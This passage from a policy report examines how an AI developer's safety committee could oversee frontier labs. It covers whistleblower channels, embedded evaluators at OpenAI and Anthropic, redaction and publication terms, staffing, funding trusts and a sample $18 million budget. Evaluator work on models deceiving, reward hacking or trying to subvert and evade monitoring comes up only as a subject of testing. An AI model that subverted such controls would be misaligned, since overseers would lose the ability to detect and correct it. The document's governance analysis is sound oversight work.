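If nobody reports anything for a year, the committee should assume that something is wrong with the channel. Suppose 500 people could use it and each has a 1 percent chance of doing so that year. The chance of no reports is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. The 1 percent is a guess, and colleagues' decisions aren't independent. But in a company that runs thousands of tests on unpredictable systems, the reason for silence is more likely to be fear or ignorance of the channel than a lack of problems.

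Other signs are easier to miss:

- An executive or company lawyer attends every session, or asks people afterwards what they said.
- The committee always meets the same few leads, who bring slides that management has approved.
- Every report is anonymous, which suggests that staff don't trust the promise of protection.
- Members learn of staff concerns from journalists or resignation essays.
- Reporters get monthly updates with no news in them, and the committee closes cases without asking the reporter anything further.
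- People who spoke to the committee leave, or miss promotions, more often than colleagues in similar jobs.

Only the committee's own staff can check for retaliation against employees who spoke to the committee, because only they should have the list of names. They could compare the list once a year with the company's records of pay, promotions and departures. The charter would have to give them access to these records for all employees, so that requesting them doesn't reveal who spoke.

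## Hiring independent evaluators who answer to the committee

In a private session, a committee may learn that an engineer doubts a test result. To find out whether the doubt is justified, the committee needs someone, such as an independent evaluator, to examine the model and its records. But if management hires the evaluator, it usually also chooses the questions, decides what the evaluator may see and reads the answers first.

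OpenAI's older contracts, for example, require evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing anything, according to excerpts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Evaluators must also keep their own findings and the terms of the contract confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, though some declined, and said that no payment depended on the results.

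Several evaluators published reports after OpenAI's review. But an evaluator who found something alarming in an unreleased model might not have been free to tell OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, so it might have counted as an outsider. In that case, the evaluator would have needed management's permission or a lawyer willing to argue that the committee wasn't an outsider. A sentence naming the committee as a permitted recipient would solve this problem, whoever hires the evaluator.

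US audit committees appoint their company's auditor themselves. Under the arrangements OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026, management is still the client, although one contract gives a safety committee a real role.

### The September pledges and the autumn pilots

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. Under the pledge, which Gyges quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

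Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12. Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies that signed the accord pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". Altman's pledge was much stronger than the accord's, which a developer could arguably satisfy by hiring one friendly consultancy for a week.

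Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. OpenAI followed on November 16 with a pilot involving METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but thinks it falls short of the pledge.

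Transluce, one of the participants, agrees about the access, describing it in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as "not comparable" to an employee's. An ordinary employee can talk to colleagues and read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the Slack messages.

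OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. Starting small is reasonable with something this new. Transluce and OpenAI have also agreed on a fuller assessment in early 2027, though the details are not final. But there were no standards in September either, when Altman promised employee-like access.

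The table compares three of the arrangements, based on press reports and the terms announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Transluce, Anthropic and Apollo Research, 2026).

| Term | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | On-site staff for six weeks, from early December | Six people for four months | Six people, since October |
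| Subject | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone could detect it | Anthropic's models and its assessments of their risks |
| Access | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety cases | Selected models and checkpoints, training and monitoring records, approved employees | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team |
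| Payment | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI supplies computing | No fee; free use of models |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Anthropic may require some redactions |
| What the evaluator may still disclose | Whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions | How redactions affected its conclusions | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

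### Who chooses the evaluator and the questions

Management chose the evaluators in all these arrangements. It can choose well, and Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's four organisations good picks, but not all of them are there to check the company. Goodfire, which analyses the internals of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and OpenAI calls those researchers the primary audience for Goodfire's findings. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire evidently values its independence, but its work still looks to Mowshowitz like contract work for OpenAI, and a committee shouldn't count it as a second opinion.

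Apollo has already had a dispute with OpenAI about scope. Apollo set out to examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developer's controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens during internal deployment, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the work. Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, said OpenAI took the job to be only "one part of one model's training".

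One of the four questions was what models do once staff are using them, and evidence from one part of training can't show that. OpenAI planned the assessment in two stages and may provide more evidence later. If it doesn't, Apollo could truthfully report that it found no subversion, and a hurried committee member could easily take that as reassurance about all OpenAI's models.

A narrow scope isn't always a problem. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers only the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Within that run, METR can sample the relevant checkpoints, set its own priorities, and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. It should be able to say something definite about the run, and readers will know that it hasn't studied the others.

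Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. A committee could pick a claim from the safety case it already receives, such as that no model has tried to avoid monitoring during internal use. The evaluator would list the findings that would disprove the claim and the records needed to look for them, and the committee would instruct management to provide those records. The evaluator would then report whether the evidence supported the claim, contradicted it or was insufficient.

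Management writes the claims under this method, so if nobody at the company has thought of a danger, the claims won't cover it and the evaluator won't look for it. A committee could reserve perhaps a fifth of the evaluator's time for questions the evaluator chooses.

### Staff approval and access

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are proper grounds for refusing someone access to a frontier model, but "conflict of interest" is vague enough to cover a researcher who once criticised the company or is friends with former staff. If management doesn't have to explain its refusals to anyone, the evaluator may start proposing people who are unlikely to cause trouble.

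Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That gives OpenAI a reason to limit its refusals. But readers will learn of a refusal only after the pilot has ended, when Transluce can no longer use the records it wanted.

Apollo's access to employees depends on a list. If an employee who is not on it approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but an employee can hardly report a problem in confidence if the company has to know about the conversation first. Few employees are likely to try to do so after Tomek Korbak said OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR.

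Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team dropped a planned test because it was running late. If nobody wrote the decision down, Apollo may find no record of it and would then need OpenAI's attestation to publish it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

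This rule has a sensible purpose, because the engineer might be mistaken and a misunderstood remark in a published report would be hard to correct. But a safety committee can interview the engineer directly, so the evaluator should be free to pass such remarks to the committee without waiting for an attestation.

### Payment and independence

Transluce and METR take no fee from the developers they assess. Most of METR's income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use large amounts of free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for the use of their models. In August 2026, METR reported on its updates page about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it can afford to turn down a developer's money.

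An unpaid evaluator doesn't depend on the company, but it also has no obligation to the committee. It can pick a different subject, finish after the release decision or leave for more interesting work. A paid evaluator can promise a report by a certain date, and if the committee controls the budget, management can't use the fee to reward a favorable report. METR might still refuse the fee because the money would originally have come from an AI company, so a charter should allow both paid and unpaid work.

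Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators that hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. One of its evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies expect to invest $1 billion each in their joint work. Accenture may well meet the criteria, because it is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner. But an investment on that scale would give its managers a reason to avoid a quarrel with Anthropic. Arthur Andersen had a similar reason when it sold consulting to Enron while auditing its accounts. A safety committee should ask for a list of all business between the company and the evaluator's whole firm, including work unrelated to safety.

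METR avoids fees, but Gyges argues that it is still too close to Anthropic to be independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for accountants, and thinks the free tokens are worth millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

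METR's published work is the best reply to the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) publicly criticized the argument in an Anthropic risk report, partly because it overlooked a substantial acceleration of AI research short of full automation. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July 15. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published either finding.

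Both reviews still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. METR has shown that it will criticise the company's reasoning, but neither review shows whether it would tell Anthropic to stop a valuable project. A committee can rely less on one organisation's willingness to object by using a second evaluator with different donors and a different social circle. It will probably have to accept some ties, because many of the people who can do this work have worked with the developers or know people who work with them.

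Gyges also thinks METR is too small, with about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands. METR's latest assessment partly supports this. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with a workload equal to about two and a half full-time people, or about half a year of one person's work. That was enough to study how quickly Anthropic is progressing, but nobody could supervise a whole frontier developer with so few people. The six staff Anthropic announced in October are an improvement, and METR's new funding should let it hire more.

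Gyges's final objection, and the hardest to answer, is that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes. Doing so would embarrass Anthropic, which has publicly promised ongoing access, but that is weak protection in a year when the findings are bad. If the committee held the contract, management would have to persuade the committee to end it.

### Disputes

Under Transluce's terms, disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions go first to its contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or raise them with the committee directly if that isn't enough. A developer adopting embedded evaluation could copy this clause, because it lets an evaluator appeal to people senior to those who refused a request.

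The committee may not meet often enough to settle disputes over records in time, though. Transluce's six-week pilot could begin and end between two regular meetings, and even a dispute that took two weeks to settle would use up a third of it. The chair or the committee's staff therefore need the authority to decide such disputes within a couple of days, and the evaluator's deadline should be extended by however long management withheld the records.

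### METR's November assessment

Between August 12 and October 29, METR conducted an assessment at Anthropic of how much AI was speeding up AI development. It published the assessment on November 5. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

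METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

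Readers could check only part of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still:

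- publish its highest-level conclusions about risk;
- disclose that Anthropic had made redactions;
- say whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material;
- list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic left in one of METR's main measurements, Anthropic's score on an index of AI capabilities. The score had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR gave two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Readers can weigh these explanations themselves, but the redactions prevent them from doing so for most of the strongest evidence, even though METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and left researchers at both organisations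 uncertain.

A committee that reads only public documents could miss details available to an outside evaluator, as two versions of Anthropic's August risk report suggest. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

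The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. A committee deciding whether to prepare for the next stage of automation would want to know both.

Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions. Publishing details of its methods could help rivals move faster, which could increase the danger METR was studying. But that reason doesn't apply to sharing the details with committee members who are bound by confidentiality.

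### Publication and the unredacted report

Evaluators may also have to wait before they publish. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors give developers time to fix problems first, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness that anyone could exploit, but much less when it describes a misleading test. In either case, the committee should get the report immediately, because it may have to decide on a release before the report is published.

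Transluce's contract contains a stricter limit. Transluce may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, so its public report will cover only models that OpenAI has released. OpenAI can defend this as protecting unreleased products, but the internal models are the ones outsiders know least about.

The best clause for a committee in the same contract says that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted version of Transluce's findings. The committee can then compare it with the public version and see what management removed. If management had removed the main reason for an unfavourable conclusion, and not just trade secrets, the committee would know which executive to question.

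A similar clause would have made little extra work for the developers in METR's review of four companies earlier in 2026. METR wrote each company a private report before the company approved what METR could disclose, so each company would only have had to send a copy to its oversight body. Anthropic could likewise send METR's full November assessment to its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### AEF-1 and the EU Code of Practice

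OpenAI is right that embedded evaluation has no settled standards, but two documents cover parts of the subject. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, its access and how openly it reports the terms of its work. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot. A committee could require the same of every evaluator, including those management hires, so that members can quickly see which evaluations had tight restrictions.

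The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, commit to having independent external evaluators test these models for serious risks, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, technical skill and adequate information security, and must agree to protect confidential information.

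The Code lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a risk in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

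The exceptions are reasonable, since there are few qualified evaluators and many minor model updates. But management first decides whether one applies, and it also appoints the evaluators. A safety committee's charter could require the company to get the committee's agreement before relying on either exception. Under the Code, developers should also give the EU's AI Office the available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. A committee should get anything the company sends to that office.

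### Which terms would change

If the committee were the client, the contract could contain the following terms.

1. **Selection.** The committee chooses the evaluator and decides whether to renew or end the contract. Management may object but has no veto.
2. **Scope.** The committee sets the questions in writing before work starts. Management can't narrow them, and the evaluator can ask to widen them.
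3. **Staff.** Management may screen the evaluator's staff for security risks and conflicts of interest. If it rejects someone, it gives the committee its reasons within five working days, and the committee decides.
4. **Access.** The evaluator sees whatever the committee is entitled to see and may talk to any employee without telling management. If management refuses a request, the evaluator tells the committee the same day.
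5. **Payment.** The committee agrees the fee and pays it from its own budget, which also covers computing. An evaluator may work without a fee.
6. **Disputes.** The chair or the committee's staff decide within two working days.
7. **Redaction.** Management may ask for changes to the public version only, giving a reason for each one. The committee decides which to accept.
8. **Publication.** The evaluator may publish its main conclusions and describe any restrictions on its work. The committee sets a limit on any delay.
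9. **Unredacted report.** The committee receives the first complete draft no later than management does, along with any disagreement the two sides have since settled.

Management will probably object most to the seventh term. A part-time member may not recognise that a harmless-looking chart reveals how the company trains its models, and a published secret can't be taken back. One compromise is to let management's redaction stand until a technical reviewer acceptable to both sides has looked at it. The committee would still have the full report in the meantime, so the delay would affect only the public.

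Other terms would stay much the same. The evaluator's staff would still work on secure company devices and sign confidentiality agreements. They would also still need management's cooperation, because even with a contractual right to a set of training records, they would need help finding them. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter as well as access.

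Evaluators hired by the committee would still have a reason to go easy on the company. Organisations such as METR and Apollo want access to frontier models for their own research, and management would still control most of that access. An evaluator might soften its report to the committee to protect future access. The committee could ask evaluators to disclose any other access they are negotiating with the company, and could treat a sudden refusal of that access after a critical report as possible retaliation.

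These terms give the committee a lot of work. It has to write the scope, compare evaluators, settle a dispute about training records within two days and read an unredacted technical report before a release. OpenAI's committee has four or five part-time members and no visible staff of its own, so if it became the client now, it might have to ask management to help run the contract.

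## Sizing the committee's technical staff and budget

OpenAI's committee has no published staff headcount to copy, so a drafter has to work one out from the tasks that part-time members can't do themselves.

### What the staff do

The staff spend most of their time reading. Before a release, they compare management's safety case with the test records, read a random sample of transcripts and ask the company about anything missing. When an incident notice arrives, they secure the logs, look for related events and tell the chair whether the incident can wait for the next meeting. They also manage the outside evaluators' contracts.

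Schuett suggests two more tasks for internal auditors that would suit these staff equally well. They could sit in on researchers' discussions of evaluation results and challenge interpretations that look too reassuring. They could also use early results to predict later ones, which would show how far to trust the tests as a guide to new situations.

The staff prepare questions for the members. A release briefing might be four pages long, with management's main claims, the weakest evidence for them and five questions for named people. Members who can't work through the file themselves will mostly ask what the staff suggest, so the staff can become another filter between the test results and the committee. To limit this, members should be able to see any record behind a briefing, and the briefing should mention disagreements among the staff.

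### Three places to put them

If the committee employs the staff, it controls their pay, promotion and dismissal, and management has no formal hold over them. A committee usually isn't a legal entity, so a nonprofit or a trust has to sign the employment contracts. If the committee is part of the company's own board, the company will be the legal employer, and the charter should reserve decisions on hiring, pay and dismissal for the committee. The weakness of having the committee employ the staff is that a few people outside the research teams won't hear about a new training method in casual conversation, so they depend on their access rights to find out.

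Staff seconded from the company can start at once, but they will return to the managers they have been checking. A committee can reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the staff itself, writing their appraisals, keeping them for at least a year and guaranteeing them a job in a different team afterwards. Seconded staff also shouldn't review their own work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) warn in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that auditors drawn from technical or safety teams may lose their independence if they audit controls they recently helped design, unless the company imposes a cooling-off period.

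The third possibility is the internal audit unit that Schuett proposes, which would work inside the company but report to the board. New global standards from the Institute of Internal Auditors took effect on January 9, 2025 (Grant Thornton, *New Global Internal Audit Standards*, 2024). Plante Moran (2024) explains that the board should approve the audit plan and the unit's budget, and that senior management may contribute but not apply pressure. If the head of audit reports to an executive for administrative purposes, the board should keep in regular contact with the head of audit without executives present. Swale Borough Council in England also lists private meetings with the head of audit among the duties in its guide for audit committee members.

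Professional standards call for internal auditors to have unrestricted access to company information, which is more than most outsiders get. But a developer without an internal audit unit does not violate them. The standards are also written for companies whose board oversees the auditors. A nonprofit's committee or an outside panel would need a contract that lets it appoint the head of internal audit, approve the unit's budget and receive its reports first.

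Internal audit suits the committee's work on systems and governance better than its work on models. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them (such as access controls, monitoring and incident response) and of governance. Auditors can check systems and governance with methods they already use in other industries, and the findings stay valid longer. Audits of models need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, and Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. An audit unit could therefore examine who can copy the weights, but it would struggle to keep up with release files.

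Schuett found that few candidates know both AI and auditing, and suggests training some AI experts in auditing and some auditors in AI. A company can start with outside help and build up its own team. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the British bank Monzo, which outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work with an outside firm, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. They favour sharing the work with an outside firm for AI developers, with an internal head who brings in specialists and can restrict the most sensitive material to employees.

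A sensible division of work would have a small staff employed by the committee handle releases and incidents, while internal audit does the slower checks of security and procedure. Engineers borrowed from the company could help with short jobs, such as finding a set of training records, where a slight bias toward their colleagues would matter little.

### How clinical trials keep results from the sponsor

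Medicine has a stronger arrangement, in which the overseers see results that the company does not. In many drug trials, neither the patients nor the sponsor (the company running the trial) knows who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. A data monitoring committee of outside experts checks whether the drug is killing people. Most members have other jobs, and the committee meets periodically.

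An independent statistician, who doesn't work on the sponsor's trial team, holds the code that links patients to treatments, prepares tables that compare the groups, and presents them to the committee in a closed session. The committee then tells the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop the trial, usually without revealing the figures. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a non-binding draft from the US drug regulator, advises sponsors on when to set up such a committee and how to run it. The law firm King & Spalding (2024) summarises the regulator's view that the committee is generally the only group with access to both safety and efficacy results by treatment during a trial.

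Sponsors normally pay for all this, so the committee's independence depends more on who handles the data than on who pays. An AI safety committee can also keep its data handling independent. One of its own staff should produce the committee's tables directly from the test records, so that members never have to start from management's version.

The secrecy used in clinical trials is harder to copy in AI development. A trial's sponsor agrees not to see the results because knowing them could bias the trial. An AI developer needs its test results to build and fix the model, and keeping a serious finding from the engineers would be dangerous. But the committee's staff could keep a private set of tests, so that developers couldn't train a model to pass them. The staff would run these tests shortly before release and give the results to the committee first and to management a day later.

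The drug industry association PhRMA has commented that an independent team may not be necessary in early-phase trials, according to RAPS, which covers regulatory affairs. A safety committee could likewise run its private tests only on models that are clearly more capable than the last one.

### Pay, clearance and capture

Developers pay researchers partly in stock. A safety committee can't do the same without giving its staff a reason to want fast releases, so it has to attract them with cash, interesting work and access to models that few people outside the companies can study. If its pay followed nonprofit or civil service scales, it could probably hire only people the developers did not want and a few who would accept less money because they believed in the work.

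Management should be able to screen the staff on the same terms as an evaluator's team, but the committee should decide any disputed rejection. Some tests of biological or nuclear knowledge may involve classified information. Government clearances can take many months, so the committee should have at least two cleared people before it needs them.

Technical knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. Someone who left a frontier laboratory two years ago may not know how the current models were trained or which tests no longer work. Hiring technical staff for fixed terms of about three years would bring in people with recent experience, and staggering the terms would prevent everyone who remembers the last serious incident from leaving at the same time.

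Turnover also makes capture more likely, because an analyst who hopes to join the developer next year has a reason not to annoy it. The committee could bar its staff from working for the developer for a period after they leave, but a longer bar will deter more good applicants. Six to twelve months on full pay seems a reasonable compromise, and the committee would have to budget for it. Friendships between the committee's staff and the developer's are harder to regulate, especially if they share offices. It would help a little to have two people read each important file, one of whom has not worked on that developer before.

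### Four ways to pay for it

The simplest method is for the company to pay whatever the committee decides it needs, as US listed companies must do for their audit committees' auditors and advisers. But management will worry about an unlimited bill, and a committee that has to ask for each payment will worry about annoying the people who make it. A charter can address both concerns by requiring the company to pay a fixed sum automatically each year and letting the committee decide on its own to spend more, up to a higher limit.

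With an endowed trust, the committee doesn't have to request money every year. To provide $18 million a year, the total in the example below, a trust that spent 4 percent of its assets annually would need $450 million. One designed to run down over ten years would need $180 million, ignoring inflation and investment returns. But the founders have to guess the committee's workload years ahead.

With a levy, every developer would pay into a common fund according to its revenue or computing power, and a separate body would divide the money among the committees. A chief executive angry at a committee couldn't then cut its budget. The US audit regulator gets its income this way, from fees on listed companies and brokers. But a levy needs a law or an unusually solid industry agreement, so a drafter working on a single charter can't count on it.

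Public funding also makes the committee financially independent of the company, but exposes it to political pressure. The US president ordered cuts to the nuclear regulator's advisory committee in 2025, and a government that buys a developer's models may not want awkward findings about them.

For a single developer, the best option is probably a trust that holds two years of the committee's budget and is topped up automatically each year. If management stopped paying, the committee would have two years to object, go to court or tell the public.

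### Meta's Oversight Board

The best evidence on trusts comes from Meta's Oversight Board, which decides whether the company was right to remove or keep particular posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta announced irrevocable contributions to the board's trust of $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in 2022, as the board reported at the time. The Oversight Board's *2022 Annual Report* puts its full-time staff at about 80, in London, Washington and San Francisco. A company under the trust employs them, so Meta does not set their pay.

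Meta kept other kinds of influence. Under the bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta selects the trustees and uses the trust's annual reports to decide how much to give next. The trustees help approve the budget, although the board's co-chairs now do too.

The later contributions were smaller or undisclosed. In 2022, Meta committed another $150 million over three years, or $50 million a year (Axios, *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board*). According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), Meta then added $30 million to fund the board through 2027, while the board made "targeted budget cuts". In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop funding the board after that. Staff were expecting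 layoffs. Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, announced for the board that it had money through 2028 but did not give the amount.

A 2024 Washington Post article, reprinted in the Sun Journal, reported that Meta had privately threatened the previous summer to pull back its support for the Oversight Board, and had pushed the board to cut costs or find other income. The board had approached YouTube, TikTok and Pinterest, among others, with little success. According to one person involved, the typical answer was "We don't need to be under the microscope." Meta's director of governance denied that the company had pressed for job cuts and said it expected to continue funding the board.

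As intended, Meta could not take back the money it had already given, but its irrevocable gifts couldn't protect staff whose jobs depended on the next one. A safety committee's trust should therefore have a formula for top-ups, so that the company doesn't decide each time whether the committee's work justifies more funding.

Money and staff also didn't get the board all the information it needed. In October 2021 the Oversight Board complained that Facebook (now Meta) had "not been fully forthcoming" about cross-check, its system for reviewing decisions on posts by high-profile users. Facebook had answered 130 of the board's 156 questions on its published cases, partly answered 12 and declined 14, but these were only the questions the board knew to ask. When Facebook referred its suspension of Donald Trump to the board, it didn't mention cross-check until the board asked whether Trump's account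 had gone through the ordinary process. It then said that the system applied to a "small number of decisions", and later admitted that this could be misleading.

The Wall Street Journal's reporting on cross-check prompted the complaint, and Facebook then agreed to share the documents behind it. The current bylaws still let Meta refuse a request if Meta decides that the Oversight Board doesn't reasonably need the information. OpenAI's nonprofit has a better term, because its own board decides what is reasonable.

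Even a staff of 80 may be small for Meta's platforms. A critic quoted in Dawn (2025) said that effective oversight would have to be "a lot bigger and a lot faster". An AI safety committee can manage with far fewer people because it deals with dozens of decisions a year, compared with the 558,235 appeals the board received in 2024.

### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind Health, a unit of Google's AI company DeepMind, took a much cheaper approach in 2016, when it appointed a panel of unpaid independent reviewers to examine its work with British hospitals. The panel published annual reports and spent part of its budget for outside advice on a security firm's audit of DeepMind's systems. That was a good use of limited money, since none of the reviewers could have done the audit in their spare time.

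The panel lasted about two years. In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the team behind Streams, its app for hospital staff, would move to Google, and that the panel was unlikely to be the right structure for a global effort. The panel could be ended without accusing the reviewers of anything or cutting their budget, because the unit they reviewed was going away. A charter should preserve the committee's rights and funding when another company or department takes over the models.

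### Computing power as a budget line

A committee needs computing power as well as money so that its staff can run models instead of only reading about them. The company controls most of the machines that can run its unreleased models.

OpenAI's experience shows that a team may not receive the resources it is promised. In July 2023 the company created a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that month that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI dissolved the team.

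OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 but set no yearly schedule, so it could fall behind for months without clearly breaking the promise. That amount would also have become a much smaller share of its total as it bought more chips.

A committee needs far less computing power than a team doing open-ended research, because it is only testing models. Its charter should specify a quarterly amount, in hours on a named type of chip or in tokens on the company's most capable internal model. The charter should also set a delivery time, perhaps two working days, and give the committee's jobs priority over research in the weeks before a release. If the computing power doesn't arrive on time, the review period should pause until it does.

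### A worked budget

The following example is for a large frontier developer with a five-member committee. The workloads and prices are assumptions, which a drafter should replace with the company's own figures.

| Task | Number a year | Staff hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 6 | 800 | 4,800 |
| Internal deployment | 6 | 400 | 2,400 |
| Serious incident | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |
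| Minor incident notice | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Outside evaluation | 4 | 200 | 800 |
| Private sessions, confidential reports, random checks, meeting papers | | | 1,400 |
| **Total** | | | **11,400** |

The 800 hours for a release include 240 for reading transcripts, with 300 transcripts in each of four risk areas. Another 240 are for running or repeating tests. The remaining 320 are for the safety case, the training and safeguard records, interviews and the briefing. AI tools would do much of the initial searching.

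After holidays, training and administration, one person might have 1,500 useful hours a year. Dividing 11,400 hours of work by 1,500 gives 7.6, so the committee needs eight analysts and engineers. With a technical head, a lawyer and a secretary, the staff comes to 11.

Each member would work about 30 days a year:

- nine on releases, at a day and a half each;
- three on internal deployments, at half a day each;
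- eight on four regular two-day meetings, including private sessions;
- four on serious incidents;
- six on site visits, training and choosing evaluators.

| Item | Basis | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 5 people for 30 days at $5,000 a day | $0.75 million |
| Technical staff | 9 people at $600,000, including benefits and overheads | $5.4 million |
| Lawyer and secretary | 2 people at $300,000 | $0.6 million |
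| Outside evaluations | 2 large at $1.2 million, 2 small at $300,000 | $3.0 million |
| Computing power | $400,000 per serious incident, $300,000 per release, $100,000 per internal deployment | $4.0 million |
| Outside lawyers, secure rooms, equipment | Lump sum | $1.25 million |
| Reserve | 20 percent of the above | $3.0 million |
| **Total** | | **$18.0 million** |

A large evaluation here means six people for four months, the size of Apollo's team at OpenAI. A small one takes half a year of one person's work, like METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic. The $400,000 budgeted for an incident is roughly what METR and Redwood used in computing credits when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The reserve is for a larger investigation than planned or a legal dispute with management. The committee should keep any unspent money so that it has no reason to spend the reserve at the end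 of each year.

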